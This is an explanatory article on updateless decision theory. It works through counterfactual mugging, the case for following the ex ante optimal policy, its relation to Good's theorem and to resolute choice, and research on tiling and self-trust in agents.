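# Updateless decision theory and when an agent should depart from the policy that was best in advance

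## What does updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that tells an agent to follow the plan that had the highest expected utility before the agent observed anything, whatever it observes afterwards. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the more familiar procedure, the agent first updates its probabilities on the evidence and then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities. For most decisions, the two procedures lead to the same action. They differ when the agent's payoff in one possible course of events depends on what it would do in another. In these cases, an agent that follows UDT will sometimes accept what looks like a loss given everything it now knows.

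### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent hears of the arrangement only after the toss, when Omega appears, reports tails and asks for the money. The offer will not be repeated, and the agent's answer affects nothing else.

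The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before making any observation, which here are one half for heads and one half for tails. Each way the world might turn out according to the prior is a *branch*. Omega's report of tails is an observation. The part of the problem that remains possible after an observation is called a *subtree*, because decision problems are often drawn as trees that fork at each chance event and each choice. A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Since the agent has nothing to decide if the coin lands heads, only two policies matter here, paying if asked and refusing if asked.

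Calculated from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Refusing is worth $0, because a refuser loses nothing on tails and gets nothing on heads. Paying is therefore the *ex ante optimal* policy, meaning it has the highest expected utility under the prior. If the agent instead calculates after tails, with the heads branch ruled out, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

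An *updateful* agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility given everything it has observed, so it refuses. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best in advance, whatever it has since observed, so it pays. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two leading theories in academic philosophy, are both updateful.

If p is the probability of heads, paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is $4,950 at p = 0.5 and −$100 at p = 0. This value is positive whenever p is above 1/101, so even an agent who gave heads a 1 percent chance would do better to pay. Although the two kinds of agent agree about the stakes and how the coin landed, they disagree about which value of p to use in the formula after hearing "tails".

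Nesov found both answers appealing. If the agent had known about the game beforehand, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, and by the $4,950 calculation it would have been right to sign. But it had no chance to do so, and Nesov asked whether it should pay anyway. One reader objected that the coin has already been tossed, so handing over $100 now cannot raise the chance of winning $10,000. Another described the opposite meeting, in which Omega apologizes and explains that it would have paid out $10,000, but it simulated the agent on tails and the agent refused. Anyone in that position would wish they had been the sort of person who pays.

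The problem doesn't require a being like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an equivalent game with cards. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws Low and shows it, Bob answers 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High, and her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden and loses 25 cents, even though the secrecy would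 have helped her only if she had drawn High.

### Where the theory came from

Some months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai (2009) published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the same forum, proposing what became known as UDT. Dai took the standpoint of an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai represented the world as a list of programs that it might be, some of which run S as a subroutine. For each possible output, S works out how those programs would run if it returned that output on input X, and it returns the output with the best expected result. S never uses X to lower the probability of worlds in which it would have received a different input, but it can ignore such a world if its choice makes no difference there.

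Dai applied this to Nesov's problem, with the sides of the coin swapped. The agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. On Dai's account, the agent pays even if Omega is fallible, as long as choosing to pay makes a favorable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these stakes, any increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

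An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In Dai's second example, an agent predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is one half at the start and four ninths if the first ball was red. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same numbers by updating.

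*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a forum post by the user AlephNeil, uses decision trees to explain why the agent behaves like a Bayesian with the urn and so strangely with Omega. Some forks in a tree are chance events and others are the agent's choices. If there are no other kinds of fork and the agent forgets nothing, an updateful agent can solve the problem by reasoning backward from the end. This method runs into difficulty when the path taken at a fork depends on what the agent's strategy prescribes for some situation, whether or not that situation ever comes about. Omega's decision on heads is a fork of this kind. It creates a *cross-branch entanglement*, meaning that the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another. The urn has no entanglements, so the prediction an agent makes after a red ball has no effect on its score in the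 branches where the first ball was white.

Dai's proposal had forerunners. A comment under Nesov's post points to a version of the mugging by von Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) credit Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choice by overall policy, and cite work by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne from 2004 and a similar procedure that Meacham proposed in 2010. They also separate two ideas within UDT. The first is to select a policy before taking observations into account, and the question of when to abandon a policy concerns this idea. The second is that the agent reasons as if it were settling the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, so an exact copy's choice, or a prediction based on the algorithm, changes along with it. This is how the agent's calculation takes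 Omega's prediction into account.

In its 2009 form, now known as UDT1, the theory had the agent choose a single output for the single input it had received. In February 2010 Dai described a problem on which this fails. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 has to judge what its choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry both options are worth $0. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well settle on A. Copy 2 settles on A by the same reasoning, and both get nothing.

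Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside, find the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and only then look up the entry for the input it received. "A if number 1, B if number 2" is one of the two best mappings, and since both copies run the same program, they pick the same one. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the two versions side by side. Let E be one complete way in which the world programs might run, and U(E) its utility. On input X, UDT1 selects the output Y with the highest value of

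Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if the agent returned Y on X. UDT1.1 selects the mapping f with the highest value of

Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then returns f(X). The input plays no part in the second sum, and f is a policy in the sense defined above. Where the probabilities M come from is a gap in both versions. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them and called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. Counterfactual mugging does not need the repair, because only one observation in it calls for a decision.

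*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a reason to call this approach "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". An agent can select a policy while still conditioning on its observations, and that will not have the desired effect. For instance, an agent that compared the policies of paying and refusing after seeing tails would give heads probability zero and select refusing.

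### The missing prior

Applying UDT to counterfactual mugging requires a prior. Nesov's story begins after the coin has landed tails. If an agent came into existence at that point, certain of tails, refusing to pay Omega would be the best policy in advance under its prior, so it could refuse and still follow UDT. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) notes that people who do the calculation construct a 50-50 prior even though the story only describes the coin landing tails, and he considers this step extremely important.

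Soon after the problem was posed, the July 2009 forum post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raised this worry by asking where the 0.5s in the calculation come from. They can't come from heads landing in half of all parallel worlds, because Nesov had added a postscript stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all of them. The remaining answer is that 50-50 was the reasonable opinion for someone who did not yet know the result.

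The agent's prior also has to include the chance of meeting beings other than Omega. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader called Caspian invented No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. In another comment, the agent is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. If Omega comes out, it tosses its coin and proceeds as before. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q, so paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that started with q at 0.4 will refuse Omega, even after Omega comes out and the agent is certain it has not met No-mega. A commenter who anticipated this asked why anyone would use "your old prior instead of your current posterior"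 (the probabilities after updating).

### Prior reasons and good reasons

Demski presents the disagreement as a conversation with an imagined defender of UDT, who argues that UDT "only deviates from optimal play on a subtree when it has a good reason". In the subtree after tails, optimal play is to keep the $100. The policy that was best in advance gives up the $100 because that policy earns $10,000 on heads.

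Demski agrees that if the agent trusts its prior, meaning that it endorses the prior as the right weighting of the possibilities, updateless choice is optimal wherever updateful choice is, and in further cases too. But he distinguishes prior reasons from good reasons. A *prior reason* counts for a policy because the prior gives weight to some branch. It is a *good reason* only if the agent would still endorse that weight after reflecting on which prior is right. The distinction makes no difference in Nesov's problem, which stipulates a fair coin, but it matters in the box problem. After Omega steps out and before it tosses the coin, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in the rest of the problem, and the agent with q at 0.4 forgoes that because of No-mega. The sacrifice is sound if the agent would stand by the 40 percent after thinking it over. But the figure might be an accident of how the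 agent first spread its probabilities, as with the world of lizards Demski imagines, whose inhabitants reward updateful behavior. In that case, the agent gives up money for a branch it has no good reason to take so seriously.

"Deviating" can therefore mean two things. A policy deviates from what is best within a subtree when it prescribes paying $100 after tails, and the defender's claim is about this kind of deviation. An agent deviates from the policy when it does something other than what the ex ante calculation prescribes, and Demski's reply allows for this second kind. An agent can leave the policy without going back to updateful choice. Suppose the agent with the box decides that 40 percent was a mistake and that No-mega deserves almost no weight, but still regards the coin as fair. It then abandons its policy of refusing and pays Omega $100, even though it has heard that the coin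 came up tails.

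## Why is the updateless policy the best one if the prior is trusted?

The case for updateless choice rests on a short proof that compares the policy an updateful agent ends up following with the policy that has the highest expected utility under the prior. The updateful agent's policy never has higher expected utility, and in a large class of problems the two policies' expected utilities are equal. Where they differ, the proof also gives the conditions under which an updateless agent accepts a loss.

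### Choosing one observation at a time

Let w stand for a branch, P(w) for its prior probability and f for a policy. Let U(w, f) be the utility the agent gets in branch w if f is its policy. The value of the policy is

V(f) = Σ P(w) × U(w, f),

where the sum runs over all branches. For the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging, V(f) is the familiar $4,950. The probabilities P(w) do not depend on the policy, so any influence the policy has on events, including its influence on what others predict, has to appear in U.

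Suppose that the agent makes one observation in each branch, that its policy has no effect on which observation that is, and that its payoff in each branch depends only on the action it takes there. This last condition is *separability*. The agent can then sort the branches into groups according to what it observes in them. The group in which it observes o contributes

Σ P(w) × u(w, f(o))

to the value of the policy. Here the sum runs over that group only, f(o) is the action the policy assigns to o, and u(w, a) is the payoff of action a in branch w. Since f(o) appears in this group's sum and in no other, the agent can pick the action that makes this sum as large as possible without changing the rest. If it does so for every observation, it has found the policy with the highest total.

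An updateful agent chooses the same actions as an updateless one, apart from ties. When it observes o, it discards the branches in which it would have observed something else, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one. This divides the score of every available action by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use the example of an even-money $1 bet on a racehorse, with a free tip beforehand. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins 70 percent of the time after a forecast of a win and 20 percent of the time after a forecast of a loss. The bet is then worth 40 cents on average after a forecast of a win and −60 cents after a forecast of a loss. Of the four possible policies, always betting is worth −10 cents, never betting is worth nothing, betting only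 after a forecast of a loss is worth −30 cents, and betting only after a forecast of a win is worth 20 cents. A bettor who doesn't compare policies in advance, but waits for the forecast and then calculates what the bet is worth, will also bet only after a forecast of a win.

### When one branch depends on another

Counterfactual mugging is not separable. Let x be 1 if the agent pays on tails and 0 if it refuses. The value of its policy is

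0.5 × 10,000x − 0.5 × 100x,

and the action on tails appears in both terms, although the first is the heads branch. An updateful agent that hears "tails" drops the first term and sets x to 0.

An updateful agent's behavior amounts to a rule that assigns an action to each observation. That rule is one of the policies an updateless agent compares, so the best policy must be worth at least as much. This follows because the highest value in a set is at least as high as the highest value in any part of the set. Ahmed and Salow, who use the same fact in a different argument, point out that it doesn't require expected utility, only that the agent can rank its options on a single consistent scale. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, and will do so when that is the best policy, which they think is usually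 the case, but an agent that conditions on its observations can't always act as if it were selecting a policy.

An updateful agent might try to close the gap by doubting whether it is the real agent. If Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating the agent being told "tails", then an agent that hears "tails" could be in the simulation. Suppose it thinks this has a probability of one half and cares about what the real agent receives. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again, and even causal decision theory, which rates actions by what they cause, recommends it. But this method doesn't work in general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that there is a simple decision problem with a single ex ante optimal policy that causal decision theory cannot reach this way, under any theory of self-locating belief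 that meets the paper's conditions.

An agent's policy can also affect what it observes. In Soares and Fallenstein's *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher who can predict a wealthy artificial agent perfectly has written a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million, so an updateful agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

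### What the agent gives up and what it gains

Let g be the ex ante optimal policy, and suppose it assigns to observation o an action that looks worse, given o, than some alternative. Let h be the policy that assigns the alternative to o and agrees with g everywhere else. Since no policy is worth more than g, V(g) ≥ V(h). Moving the branches in which the agent observes o to one side and all the others to the other side gives

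Σ P(w) × [U(w, h) − U(w, g)] ≤ Σ P(w) × [U(w, g) − U(w, h)],

where the left-hand sum runs over the branches in which the agent observes o and the right-hand sum over the rest. The left side is the loss the agent accepts after o by staying with g, weighted by the prior. The right side is what g gains in the other branches, weighted in the same way. An updateless agent therefore accepts a loss after an observation only if the prior-weighted gain elsewhere is at least as large. If the problem is separable, changing the action at o changes nothing elsewhere, the right side is zero, and the agent accepts no loss at all.

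In the mugging, the policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × $100 = $50 and an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so it beats refusing by $4,950. If the probability of heads were below 1/101, the expected loss would exceed the expected gain, and refusing would be the best policy.

The blackmail case works the same way if the researcher is fallible. Suppose there is a probability r that the researcher will release the virus whatever the agent's policy, and that otherwise the researcher releases it only against an agent that would pay. Refusing costs an extra $50 million in the first case and saves $100 million in the second. Refusing is therefore the best policy as long as 50r ≤ 100(1 − r), or r ≤ 2/3.

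This inequality expresses what the imagined defender of UDT in Demski's dialogue claims, that UDT departs from the best play in a subtree only for a good reason, but it guarantees only that the reason is good according to the prior. In the problem of the box that may contain No-mega, the being who rewards refusal, an agent that gives No-mega a 40 percent chance refuses to pay Omega. In the subtree that begins when Omega steps out, the agent forgoes $4,950, which counts for $2,970 at its prior weight of 0.6. In exchange it gains $10,000 with a weight of 0.4, which counts for $4,000. The inequality holds here as it does for a fair coin, and it would still hold if the 40 percent were an accident.

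Comparing g and h also does not always find the best policy. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, define an agent's preferences after a signal by comparing whole plans that differ only after that signal. They prove that a plan that is optimal in advance passes this test at every signal, but a plan can pass at every signal without being optimal. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks it to choose A or B. Omega pays $10 if the agent would choose B whichever side comes up, $1 if it would choose A whichever side comes up, and nothing otherwise. An agent whose policy is to choose A on both sides would get nothing if it changed only one of those choices, so the policy passes at both heads and tails, even though choosing B on both sides would pay $10.

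Grant and colleagues prove that passing everywhere guarantees optimality exactly when the agent's preferences are *decomposable*. Roughly, this means that if switching to another plan only when an event occurs is no improvement, and switching only when it doesn't occur is no improvement, then switching in both cases is no improvement either. In their setting, each choice affects only the outcomes that follow its own signal, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has decomposable preferences. If a choice can also affect outcomes that follow other signals, the agent may have to compare complete policies.

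### Good's theorem on free information

The updateless agent's willingness to disregard what it has learned seems to conflict with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by collecting free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

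The racehorse example illustrates the theorem. Without the tip, the bettor can only choose between always betting and never betting, and the better of these is worth nothing. With the tip, the bettor can choose among all four policies, and the best is worth 20 cents. Adding options cannot lower the maximum, so an agent does at least as well if it can make its action depend on the answer to a question. Ahmed and Salow call this first half of the theorem Conditionality and regard it as close to a platitude. The second half is that an agent that learns the answer and then maximizes will follow the best of the enlarged set of policies. The argument above for separable problems proves this half.

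If the agent in the mugging had to tell Omega, before seeing the coin, what it would do on tails, it would agree to pay, and its expected gain would be $4,950. If it is updateful and sees the coin first, it refuses to pay on tails, and its expected gain is zero. By its own prior calculation, seeing the coin first lowers its expected gain by $4,950, even though the information is free.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* spells out what Good's proof assumes. The state of the world and the agent's act together fix the consequence, gathering the information does not affect the state in any relevant way, and the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then maximize. If the state is just how the coin landed, the mugging violates the first assumption, because whether the agent gets the $10,000 on heads depends on what it would do on tails. If the state also includes Omega's prediction,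 the first assumption holds but the second fails, because showing an updateful agent the coin changes what it does on tails and therefore what Omega predicts.

A similar failure occurs in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a variant in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. It recommends taking one box while the contents are unknown and both boxes once they are known. An agent that expects to follow this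 advice pays the dollar to stay ignorant. If the predictor never errs, the agent ends with $999,999, compared with $1,000 if it had looked. An updateless agent whose calculation treats the prediction as depending on its policy can look for free, take only the opaque box whatever it sees, and end with $1,000,000.

Causal decision theory has a related problem. Maher (1990) shows in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that an agent following the theory will sometimes turn down a free observation when it knows it will also use the theory for its later choices.

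A policy of ignoring information protects an agent only from harm that comes through its own response to that information. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, even if the reader had resolved to pick it regardless. So an updateless reader also does best not to find out.

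### What the proof takes as given

The proof uses the same prior P(w) to evaluate g and h before and after the observation. If the agent comes to endorse different probabilities, the policy that maximized the old sum may not maximize the new one. The sum also has to include every branch that matters, because a possibility the agent never thought of contributes nothing to V, however much depends on it.

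The agent's utilities also have to stay fixed, and the value of a policy has to be a sum of separate contributions from each branch. Some common preferences don't fit this form, such as those in the Allais paradox, which Ahmed and Salow discuss. It can be set up as a lottery with 100 numbers. Many people would rather win $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 than $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, many of the same people switch, because the second option now guarantees a million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes produces both preferences, since the extra prize adds the same amount to each option. If someone with these preferences learns before choosing that the number is 11 or lower, the two choices become identical, so this person must abandon the original ranking in at least one of them. In that case, the best plan in advance differs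 from the best choice afterwards, even without any predictor or entanglement.

The agent also has to know U(w, f) for every policy, including the ones it will never adopt. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a second blackmail problem, in which the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from a stolen copy of its original source code. An agent using a version of causal decision theory that selects whole policies refuses to pay in the first blackmail problem but pays in this one. It concludes that nothing it decides now can affect what the researcher infers from the old code, so a policy of refusing brings no benefit. A UDT agent refuses because it treats itself and the copy as running the same algorithm. Both agents select policies, but they predict different outcomes for the same policy. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there was still no fully satisfactory account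 of how to work out what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output.

Soares and Fallenstein also take the sets of possible actions and observations as given. To follow a policy, an agent has to be able to tell which observation it has made, and Ahmed and Salow describe a case where it can't. A clock without markings has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance identifies the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, the agent's evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the agent will buy a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, and it will lose because 53 is odd. When the hand points to an even number, the agent will bet on "odd" and lose again. The policy "bet on odd when the middle of the range is odd, and on even when it is even" would win 40 cents every time, but the agent can't carry it out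 because it doesn't know which range its evidence leaves open.

Finally, the agent has to be able to find the best policy. With two actions and 100 possible observations, a separable problem takes 100 comparisons, one for each observation. If the choices are entangled enough, the agent may have to search all 2^100 (about 10^30) complete policies.

### Demski's concession

A way of choosing is optimal in a decision problem if it leads to the highest V. Under these assumptions, updateless choice is optimal in every decision problem where updateful choice is, and in some others too, as Demski concedes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

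Updateless choice is optimal in every problem that meets the assumptions, while updateful choice is optimal only in all separable problems and some entangled ones. For example, if Omega offered only $50 on heads, paying would be worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25, and both kinds of agent would refuse. With Nesov's stakes, only the updateless agent gets the highest V. Updateless choice is optimal even in a world that rewards updateful behavior, such as Demski's world of lizards, because an updateless agent that was certain of living there would adopt an updateful policy. An exception would have to reward agents for how they reach their decisions, regardless of the resulting policy, and V(f) does not include such rewards.

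The concession is about expected utility under the prior, and the updateful agent can still come out ahead in a particular branch. After tails, it is $100 richer than the updateless agent. It can also reply that it evaluates actions by its current probabilities, and that refusing is the best action by that measure. Isaacs and Levinstein remark that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard of optimality, and the proof does not show that V is the right standard once the coin has landed. The justification for using V then has to come from the agent's trust in its prior. Demski observes that people artificially assume the prior is good when they set up a decision problem.

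## Is it inconsistent to abandon the plan after learning more?

Suppose the agent trusts its prior completely. It agrees that the coin was fair and that, before the toss, a policy of paying Omega was worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Omega then reports tails, and the agent keeps its $100. Whether the agent has contradicted itself depends on what it planned to do before the toss. Its choice can look inconsistent because the best plan already covered the case of tails, and the agent dropped that plan when tails came up.

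### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent can abandon a plan only if it had the chance to make one. So suppose that, unlike in Nesov's story, Omega explains the game on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday. Philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a decision spread over time like this.

A *naive* chooser picks whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. On Monday it plans to pay. On Tuesday, after the coin lands tails, it compares its options again, finds that refusing is $100 better, and refuses. Omega can foresee this, so the naive chooser would have received nothing on heads either, and the $4,950 it expected was never available.

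A *sophisticated* chooser first works out what it will do later and then plans around that. Starting from the end of the tree, it sees that it will refuse to pay after tails. It therefore can't carry out a plan to pay, however good that plan looks on Monday, and when it refuses on Tuesday it does what it expected to do.

A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best in advance and then carries it out because it is the plan. It pays on Tuesday, and its expected gain is the full $4,950. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in a 1990 book.

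The first two choosers act differently if someone offers on Monday to sell them, for $1, a contract that would force them to pay Omega. The naive chooser declines because it believes it will pay anyway. The sophisticated chooser buys the contract, which raises its expected gain from zero to $4,949. The resolute chooser doesn't need the contract.

An agent is dynamically inconsistent, in the usual sense, if it makes a plan, starts to act on it and then fails to follow it. Of the three choosers, only the naive one does this. The sophisticated chooser refuses to pay after tails without breaking any plan, so refusing is not in itself dynamically inconsistent.

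Sylvester Kollin made this point in a forum discussion of updatelessness, replying to a post that called causal and evidential decision theory dynamically unstable because their followers want to commit to paying but don't pay when the time comes. Kollin said that a sophisticated chooser would not pay either, yet is dynamically consistent. Wei Dai, checking that he had understood the terms, suggested that the relevant property might instead be whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated chooser apparently would not, since before hearing how the coin landed it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

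Kollin pointed out that philosophers already had a name for something similar. A decision theory is *self-recommending* if an agent that uses it to choose among decision theories finds it permissible. Brian Skyrms discussed the idea in 1982 and Richard Pettigrew in 2023. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might not be self-recommending, although he thought this could depend on how one interprets it.

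The post's author then defined a theory as stable if it always leads to the same acts as its resolute version. Kollin said this sounded question-begging. A sophisticated chooser that refuses Omega is unstable by this definition just because it isn't resolute, and someone who thinks it should be resolute still has to say why.

In Nesov's original story, the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it has made no plan. The naive and sophisticated choosers both refuse to pay. A resolute chooser that only keeps plans it has already made has no plan to follow here. An updateless agent still pays, because it needs no earlier plan. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) informally describes UDT as choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to, had it considered that it might end up in this situation. It is hard to say whether McClennen's resolute chooser would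 also pay. Kollin found McClennen's presentation unclear, because resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a particular sensitivity to how a situation came about.

### Can a good disposition produce an irrational act?

One can accept that agents disposed to pay do better on average and still deny that paying is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory* against a close relative of UDT, the functional decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent following this theory evaluates an option by supposing that the theory recommends it and working out what would follow.

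According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long accepted that an agent can benefit from being irrational. In one of his examples, the police have arrested a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing shortens the woman's sentence whatever the clone does, by five years if the clone confesses and by one if the clone stays silent. Two rational prisoners therefore confess and serve five years each, while two irrational ones stay silent and serve one. On this view, staying silent is still irrational, even though the second pair serve less time.

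Schwarz makes a similar case against refusing blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how victims react, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed, and no available choice can change that. But he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

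He also disputes that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Among agents who are all facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better, but those who refuse may do better if we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. The mugging can be scored in the same two ways. Refusers do better among agents that have just heard "tails", and payers do better on average over both sides of the coin. Schwarz allows that the second score makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the engineer could also change what the agent cares about. If the woman minded her clone's sentence as much as her own, following causal decision theory would lead her to stay silent, and a victim proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse to pay. He suggests that evolution may have solved such problems this way.

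Defenders of updateless choice reject the standard under which paying is irrational. In the discussion where Kollin and Dai debated consistency, Yudkowsky wrote that an updateless agent never accepted that rational choice means doing what is best in the branch where it finds itself. On his account, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch. An agent that learns this way has no conflict with its past self and no reason to avoid information.

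The past self may well have wanted the agent to update, as an example from Demski and colleagues shows. Omega tosses a biased coin and asks the agent for $10 on tails, while on heads the agent can win $100. All biases are equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses before the decisive one. Suppose these leave it 99 percent sure of tails. In one version of the game, Omega awards the prize on heads if the agent would have paid after seeing these same demonstration tosses. Paying is then worth 0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $10 = −$8.90, so the best policy in advance is to refuse after evidence like this. In the other version, the chance of the prize on heads is the overall probability that the agent would pay, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. Being willing to pay after lopsided evidence therefore raises the chance of the prize in every heads branch. Divided by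 the probability of seeing such evidence, the expected gain is 0.5 × $100 = $50 and the expected cost is 0.99 × $10 = $9.90, so the best policy is to pay. An updateless agent thus updates on the demonstration only in the first version, and it keeps to its plan in both.

Schwarz has one example in which even lifetime success favors causal decision theory. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he highly values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have the child. A man with the same father who followed causal decision theory would stay childless and have a much better life. But the example depends on treating the son's choice and the father's as outputs of one algorithm. An agent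 can follow the policy that was best in advance without believing that its choice also determines its father's, so the example is not an objection to policy selection itself.

### Would an agent keep its own way of deciding?

The two sides agree about which acts do better in which branches, so more examples of this kind are unlikely to settle their disagreement. Dai's question about self-rewriting seems more promising, because it lets us judge a decision theory by what its own followers would choose. Demski and colleagues think a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent, although they call avoiding this inconsistency a rather strict condition on rationality.

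They call passing the test *tiling*. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. The properties tile if earlier moments trust later ones. Whether they do depends on which modifications are possible, since an agent might be content with itself only because it cannot make the change it would want.

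Updateful choice does not tile in the mugging, because an updateful agent that could rewrite itself on Monday would become one that pays. The optimality proof implies the same for any problem where updateful behavior is worth less in advance than the best policy, provided the agent can make the change early enough and lose little by making it. In Demski's 2024 dialogue, the imagined defender of UDT uses this argument against every compromise between updateful and updateless choice, saying that an agent that updates will have an incentive to make itself updateless.

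This argument has two gaps. An agent that wants to change itself will want to become whatever is best by its present theory, which may not be an updateless agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor examines the agent's DNA at birth. An adult who follows causal decision theory has no reason to commit to taking one box, because nothing they do now can affect the prediction. An updateless agent would take one box. So the causal agent has a reason to rewrite itself only for predictions that haven't been made yet.

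Demski replies to the defender that even if every updating agent wants to become updateless, an updateless agent might also want to become something else. He said in 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, and that its stability was therefore only a conjecture. He also suspected that an agent with a poor prior would modify itself out of ignorance.

### What *Understanding Trust* proves

In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published several such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They begin with a way to compare an agent that modifies itself with one that doesn't. Suppose a robot can resolder its circuits on Monday so that it must pay after tails. For every act like this, they assume another that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, such as going through the motions with the soldering iron switched off. An agent's *effective policy* replaces each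 real modification with its pretend version and adds the behavior that the modification would have forced. For the robot that solders, the effective policy is to pretend to solder on Monday and pay after tails.
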